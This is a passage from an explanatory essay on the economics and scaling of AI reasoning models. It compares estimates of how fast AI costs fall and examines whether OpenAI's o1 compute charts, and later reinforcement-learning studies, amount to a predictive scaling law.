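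By this standard, the o1 test-time chart and the o3 result are clear cases of inference scaling. An AIME problem stays the same size however long o1 thinks about it, and the o3 preview cost roughly a thousand times as much as a person on the same puzzle. Greenblatt suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was not inference scaling in this sense, though he thinks some advances, such as those behind gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came from using much more compute productively.

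That suspicion is hard to check, and Greenblatt's graphs use invented data to illustrate the idea. Ord has argued for the opposite view, that the cost of running AI agents may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can complete, which METR measures by the time a person would need. This would raise the agents' cost relative to people. But in his discussion thread, Tremlett and Ord (2026), Ord said the METR data had given him only weak evidence of a noisy trend. He added that METR's results might keep improving partly because of higher spending, which a measure that ignores cost would not show.

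The dispute therefore depends on how the cost per hour of equivalent human work has changed for the best models. One reader of Greenblatt's post doubted that this cost would stay constant outside well-defined tasks. A software engineer spends much of the day working out what the job is, and an AI without that knowledge may explore many wrong approaches. Its costs could grow faster than the size of the task.

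AI can remain much cheaper than a person for small tasks even after a steep rise in cost. In data from Gundlach and colleagues, the median model of those that were ever among the best value on GPQA Diamond cost $0.08 to run on all 198 questions, or about 0.04 cents per question. A thousandfold rise would bring that to about 40 cents per question, probably still far below what a specialist would charge.

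### Estimates of the yearly fall

Economists usually measure price changes across a whole market rather than for the cheapest way to reach one score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) does this for text and code models sold to developers, using 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. Its main index tracks the price of a model of constant capability from January 2025 to July 2026.

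The price per token fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in natural logarithms). An index that tracked each existing model's own price would have fallen only 7%, because companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Nearly all of the improvement came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price.

The table gives the main estimates as the factor by which the price of a given level of performance falls each year, with uncertainty intervals in brackets where the studies give them. The first row is Ord's assumption.

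| Estimate | What it measures | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, for Forethought | Compute cost of a given result | 4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given GPQA Diamond score | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given practice AIME score | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Epoch AI | Cost of a given ability, rough overall estimate | 5 to 10 |
| Zhu | Price per token at constant capability | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) |

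Zhu's figure is much lower partly because it averages over all the models on sale, including ones a careful buyer would avoid. The index also weights every model equally, regardless of use. For a subset of 56 models with usage data from 2025, the price fell about sevenfold a year with equal weights and about 21-fold when Zhu weighted the models by use. The subset is too small to correct the main index, but it shows that the choice of models and weights can greatly change the estimate.

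Half of the total fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini caused the first drop when they entered the data, and small versions of GPT-5 caused the second. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Prices in this market drop in steps, so a steady yearly rate, like the one in Ord's forecast, describes them poorly.

Zhu's result also depends on how the study measures capability. Six of the benchmarks used to build the scale showed signs that some models may have seen the questions in training. Removing them barely changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the estimated fall from 0.51 to 0.34 a year, and the interval then included zero. The index depends on the distances between models as well as their order, and contaminated benchmarks can distort those distances.

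Price per token is also the wrong measure for someone who buys finished work, because models differ in how many tokens they use. The first version of Zhu's paper reported that the price per completed task had fallen, but the revised version withdraws that claim. Zhu had applied token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to every earlier month, and the new estimates do not show whether the price rose or fell. Zhu also cites a report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, which found that the cost of completing tasks at a given level had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. That estimate follows the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models used in the estimate, too few to test it.

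## Do the charts amount to a scaling law?

Lower prices let users buy more thinking, but that helps only if accuracy keeps rising with compute. Many people took the o1 charts as evidence that it would, and called them a scaling law or a new paradigm. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's performance from the compute, data or parameters a developer uses. Developers use these formulas to plan large training runs, so calling the charts a scaling law implies that they can predict performance, not just that accuracy rose with compute.

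### What people claimed

On launch day, Altman told an audience at the University of Michigan that o1 was "a new paradigm", according to statements collected by Thompson (2024). Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that o1 thinks for seconds but that the company wanted later versions to think for "hours, days, even weeks". He asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In January 2025, Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, said that o1 did with a model of GPT-4's size what would otherwise take the compute of a GPT-7 or GPT-8.

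Brown also discussed the test-time chart in an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, called "inference-time scaling laws" a monumental result, similar to the scaling laws of pre-training, and apologised for the hype. Brown agreed that the result was "pretty profound". He described thinking time as a dimension for scaling that was "so far pretty untapped" and said the ceiling was higher than many people had appreciated.

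Later in the interview, the researchers were more cautious. Brown said that a model "clearly gets in diminishing returns as you think for longer". His colleague Hunter Lightman said nobody knew yet how the approach would scale to very hard theorems, and that a model might need to think for a thousand years to solve some of them.

Outside OpenAI, Ryan Kidd wrote in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* that AI was probably entering a new scaling paradigm, in which using more compute to answer questions "reliably improves model performance". In early posts on AI forums, some people claimed that the test-time chart removed one of the last hard barriers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most mental work. Others saw no upper limit on what more thinking time could do.

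ARC Prize called test-time scaling "the big new story" but argued that AGI still needed new ideas. In its view, o1 had moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, but still worked by fitting a curve to its training data.

A long reply to Kidd's post, apparently by the essayist Gwern, instead compared searching for longer when answering to a stimulant that raises the score at once but "asymptotes hard", so developers soon need a smarter model. In this view, o1 is most useful for producing training data. When o1 solves a problem after many dead ends, its developer can remove them and train the next model on the clean solution. Thinking would then be one of the inputs to training, and users might never see the most expensive models.

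### Three claims inside "new paradigm"

People who called o1 a new paradigm could mean that developers can trade off thinking against training, that the gains continue over many orders of magnitude, or that thinking is a cheaper way to get a capable model. Any of these could be true without the others.

The possibility of trading thinking time for performance was known before o1. Brown told Sequoia that AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than top humans if it had to move immediately. AlphaGo's search method did not work for poker, and Brown thought o1's advance was a general way of thinking longer.

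Thompson quotes two studies that estimate how far one kind of compute can replace the other. Jones's study of board games, one of the two sources behind Ord's rate, found that each tenfold increase in training compute cut the test-time compute needed by a factor of about 15. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training compute would cut it by a factor of about 225, well short of the thousandfold that Ord assumes. The other study, by Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, was published a month before o1. It found that extra test-time compute could make a small model outperform one 14 times larger, provided the small model already solved some of the problems. It also found that more pre-training was likely to help more on harder questions, and that the two kinds of compute were not "1-to-1 'exchangeable'".

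OpenAI's charts don't show how the compute they measure trades off against pre-training compute, because neither chart varies pre-training. They also cover far too small a range of compute to support Brown's hope of models that think for weeks. Going from ten seconds to a week multiplies thinking time by about 60,000, or almost five tenfold increases. At 30 points per tenfold increase, that would add 143 points, which is impossible on an exam scored out of 100. His claim must therefore be about much harder tasks, where a model that thinks for seconds scores close to zero. OpenAI's announcement included no curve for such a task, and other researchers have found tasks on which longer thinking barely helps.

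Brown said that the benefit of longer thinking depends on the task. Thinking for two years about the capital of Bhutan does not make a person more likely to get it right. More time does help with a Sudoku puzzle, because solutions are hard to find but easy to check. He thought science and mathematics problems tended to be like Sudoku in this way, and that this was a large part of why o1 did well on them.

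The claim of a cheaper route had the least support at launch. On ARC Prize's 400 public puzzles, o1-preview scored 21.2% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21%, but o1-preview took roughly 14 times as long, at 4.2 minutes per puzzle compared with 0.3. Reaching a given score has since become far cheaper, but OpenAI's charts contain no prices, so they could not have been used to predict that.

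### What the pre-training laws contain

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern for this kind of research. It measured cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next, averaged over a large amount of text. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69, and if it gives it 1%, the loss is 4.6.

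The loss fell as a power law with model size, amount of data and compute. For compute, the formula is

loss = *k*·*C*^(−*γ*)

where *k* and *γ* are constants fitted to the results. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by the same percentage. If *γ* is 0.05, for example, the cut is 11% per tenfold increase and 3.4% per doubling. These returns diminish steeply too, so a scaling law does not have to describe an efficient process. What made the laws useful was their regularity, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude.

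Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found that model size should grow with compute to the power 0.73 and the amount of data with compute to the power 0.27. With 100 times the compute, a developer would make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text.

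Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues revised this rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, give the formula as

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, and the other letters are fitted constants. Training takes about 6*ND* operations. For a fixed number of operations, the loss is lowest where *αA*/*N*^*α* equals *βB*/*D*^*β*. When *α* and *β* are nearly equal, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays about the same at every scale. With 100 times the compute, the best choice is therefore a model about ten times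 larger, trained on about ten times as much text. The usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule on a larger model. They trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text and did better on a wide range of tests. This tested the rule for dividing compute but did not test a forecast of the loss. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, say that neither of the two original studies validated its forecasts at larger scales, and credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with doing so in 2024.

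Researchers are still revising the formulas. *Skaling* (2026) adds a term for how model size and data interact, and finds that in one set of experiments the best number of tokens per parameter falls slowly as compute grows. The laws predict loss better than they predict what a model can do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that models trained with similar compute differ substantially in reasoning and in following instructions, partly because of post-training.

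### The o1 charts by the same standard

The table compares OpenAI's two charts with what the pre-training studies supplied.

| Part of a scaling law | Pre-training studies | o1 charts |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Average loss on a large amount of text | Share of AIME problems solved |
| Formula | Power law with fitted constants | None published |
| Range | Over seven orders of magnitude for some trends | About two on each axis, by Ord's reading |
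| Forecast tested on a larger run | Yes, in DeepSeek's later work | None |
| Rule for dividing a budget | Yes, tested with Chinchilla | None |

The charts measure exam accuracy instead of loss, but this is a smaller problem than it looks. Accuracy is closer to what users want, though it has a ceiling, and an exam of 30 problems gives noisy results. OpenAI could have reduced the noise with a larger test and the effect of the ceiling by plotting log-odds.

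The missing formula matters more because a reader would need it to make a forecast. A straight line and an S-curve fit the points on the test-time chart almost equally well, but they predict very different results for ten times more thinking. OpenAI's later chart for o3 extended the training curve by another tenfold increase in compute, but OpenAI had published no prediction to compare it with.

Two separate curves also can't show a developer how to divide compute between RL and thinking. That would require the accuracy for many combinations of the two, such as a full test-time curve for each dot on the training chart. OpenAI claimed that the constraints on scaling o1 differed from those on pre-training, but it did not publish enough for a reader to plan a training run.

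The charts show a regular trend over a limited range. Calling that a scaling law in September 2024 was premature, though it was reasonable to expect that someone would find one.

### Open experiments on reinforcement learning

Thirteen months after the o1 announcement, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues published the first large open study of the training curve, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used over 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A single run took 100,000 of those hours, the same number they give for the RL of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, though DeepSeek used an older chip.

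Their formula gives *R*, the share of problems the model solves after RL with compute *C*:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the starting score and *A* is the ceiling. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. For the 100,000-hour run, the fitted values were about 10,900 GPU-hours for *M*, 1.7 for *B* and 64.5% for *A*. The table shows what these values imply.

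| RL compute, GPU-hours | Share of the total gain reached |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,900 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% |

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, then let the run continue to 100,000. The results closely followed the forecast. The researchers don't give a single figure for the prediction error, but a fit to the whole run put the ceiling at 65.5%, one point above the forecast. Three identical smaller runs suggested that a difference of up to two points could be chance.

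The forecast covered only a doubling of compute, on a part of the curve where the formula left at most three points to gain. That is a much easier test than predicting the steep part, but a forecast could still fail it. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law of the kind used for pre-training to the same early results, it predicted a ceiling of 100%. Leaving out more of the early data lowered the predicted ceiling to 74%, which was still far too high.

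The curve also rises and flattens much faster than o1's. At a *B* of 1.7, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes about 13 times the compute. By Ord's readings, o1's training curve rose steadily from 33% to 66% over a hundredfold range of compute. Fitting the formula to that rise would give a *B* of about 0.3 if the ceiling is 100%, and still only about 0.6 if it is 70%. Either OpenAI's method kept improving the model over a wider range of compute, or the dots on its chart include the effects of other changes, such as longer answers or new problems.

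The early flattening probably occurred partly because the open experiments kept the training problems fixed. Extra compute meant more passes through the same 53,000 or so mathematics problems, and training stopped using those the model had nearly mastered. Cursor kept adding harder problems while it trained Composer. A developer who does that could move to a new curve each time the old one flattens, but nobody has published a formula that describes this progression.

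The fitted law also predicts success on 1,000 problems held back from that training set, not on an outside exam. Scores on the 2024 AIME rose with compute too, but Khatri and colleagues left open how well results transfer from one set of problems to another. With small batches (fewer problems per model update), scores on outside tests stalled while the score on the held-back problems kept rising.

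### How far the training recipe matters

In pre-training, developers have largely converged on methods that scale predictably. In RL, the ceiling itself depends on details that never appear on a compute axis:

- Calculating the model's output probabilities with more digits of precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe.
- Letting the model write answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 61% to 64.5%, but the model needed over four times the compute to make half of its gain.
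- Using Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, raised the ceiling to 71%. It passed the smaller model's score with a sixth of the RL compute.

Several popular recipes failed before their performance levelled off. A version of DeepSeek's method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers reached the length limit and were cut off. Khatri and colleagues also found that a method could outperform another on a small compute budget but do worse on a large one. The curve for one recipe is therefore a poor guide to another, and OpenAI has not published the recipe for o1. *A Survey of Scaling in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes results in this area as a "structured, saturating scaling pattern", which is fair if each recipe has its own saturation point.

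Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a harder test of prediction in October 2026, though with game-playing agents rather than language models. They trained agents on Starpilot and Craftax, two games whose levels a program generates. From small runs, they fitted scaling laws to predict how well larger runs would do, how large the model should be and which training settings would work best. At ten times the compute, the predicted settings scored 32.0 on Starpilot and 63.5 on Craftax, compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best settings they could find. They then used the laws to plan a run with 100 times the compute, which set a new record on Craftax.

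They succeeded partly by changing the measure. The average game score did not rise smoothly enough to extrapolate, because the size of a reward in a game does not track how much the agent has learned. So they compared every pair of agents on the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The rating rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, by about 241 points per tenfold increase on Starpilot. On the usual Elo scale, that means an agent trained with ten times as much compute as another would beat it on about 80% of levels.

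An Elo rating is a form of log-odds, so it has no upper limit, whereas an accuracy curve has to flatten as it nears 100%. The result gives some support to the idea that a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis can be a real law if researchers choose the right scale for performance, but it doesn't show that exam accuracy follows such a law.

Even among these games, the best model size for Craftax did not grow steadily at small budgets. Zheng and colleagues connect this to ray interference, a known problem in which the skills an agent already has shape its experience and slow its learning of other skills. They conclude that scaling laws need not exist for every RL environment, so a curve measured on mathematics may not extend to office work or scientific research.

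### Dividing compute between training and thinking

The simplest way to study training and thinking together is to vary both and test the model on the same exam. *T1* (2025), a paper on an open reasoning model, did this four months after OpenAI's announcement. It plots accuracy on the 2024 AIME against the maximum answer length, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, with separate curves for the model before RL and at four stages of RL training. The chart shows what more training does at each length, which is close to what o1's readers lacked. But it covers only a 16-fold range of length, and it measures training in steps rather than compute, though each step takes more compute as answers grow longer.

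Roberts and colleagues fitted a joint law for pre-training and repeated sampling. They added to the loss formula a term that shrinks as the number of samples, *k*, grows. They then fixed separate compute budgets for training and answering, and searched for the best model size, amount of text and number of samples. A smaller model uses less compute per sample, so it gets more samples from the same budget. On a budget equal to one pass through Chinchilla, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters gets ten samples.

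The best plan was to train a much smaller model on far more text than 20 tokens per parameter. To check this, the researchers trained such models, which did better than models that followed the Chinchilla rule. The rule for pre-training therefore depends on how the model will be used, which supports the claim that the compute used for answering is a real second input.

The study differs greatly from o1, though. Its 106 models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and none had been trained with RL. It counted a problem as solved if any sample was right, which in practice requires a perfect checker to pick out the right sample. The reply to Kidd's post, written over a year earlier, also contains an objection to this kind of result. Small models trained on extra text are the best choice only if developers cannot train a large model and then compress it, but developers can do that.

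*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), a theoretical paper, studies the same choice in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The basic rule is to keep training until an extra unit of compute would bring the same gain whether it went to training or to more attempts at answering. But training can also make each later attempt more useful, and while it does, the developer should use more compute for training than the basic rule suggests. A formula that adds the gains from RL and thinking, like the one used to calculate the split of one part RL to two parts thinking, leaves out this effect.

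*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) keeps total RL compute roughly constant and compares spending it on a larger model, more attempts at each problem, more updates to the model or better scoring of the attempts. All four would count as "train-time compute" on OpenAI's axis. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* points out that scaling laws for pre-training leave out what happens afterwards, while those for RL take the pre-trained model as given. Its chess experiments are a first step towards joining the two.

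### Epoch AI's capability index

Even a complete scaling law for training and thinking would not be enough to determine how much AI improves in a year. Epoch AI measures that improvement with an index that scores models on a single scale based on their results on many benchmarks. It found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. OpenAI announced o1 five months later, but the timing alone does not show that the two trends in its charts caused the acceleration.

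The dates fit only roughly. Few models set a new record on such an index, so the estimated turning point could easily be off by some months. Reasoning models may well explain much of the change, but they arrived alongside better training data, better algorithms, tools such as web search, and cheaper models trained on the output of larger ones, all of which also raise the index.

The yearly rate of improvement depends on both the gain from each tenfold increase in compute and how fast compute grows. The o1 charts show only the gain, and only on one exam. Developers could have produced an acceleration just by scaling up RL quickly from a small base. Epoch AI forecasts that such an acceleration would fade once RL compute could grow no faster than the rest of training.

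Benchmarks may also exaggerate the effect, because they usually need answers that can be graded automatically, and RL works best on such tasks. An index built from benchmarks could accelerate more than AI's usefulness in work that is hard to check.
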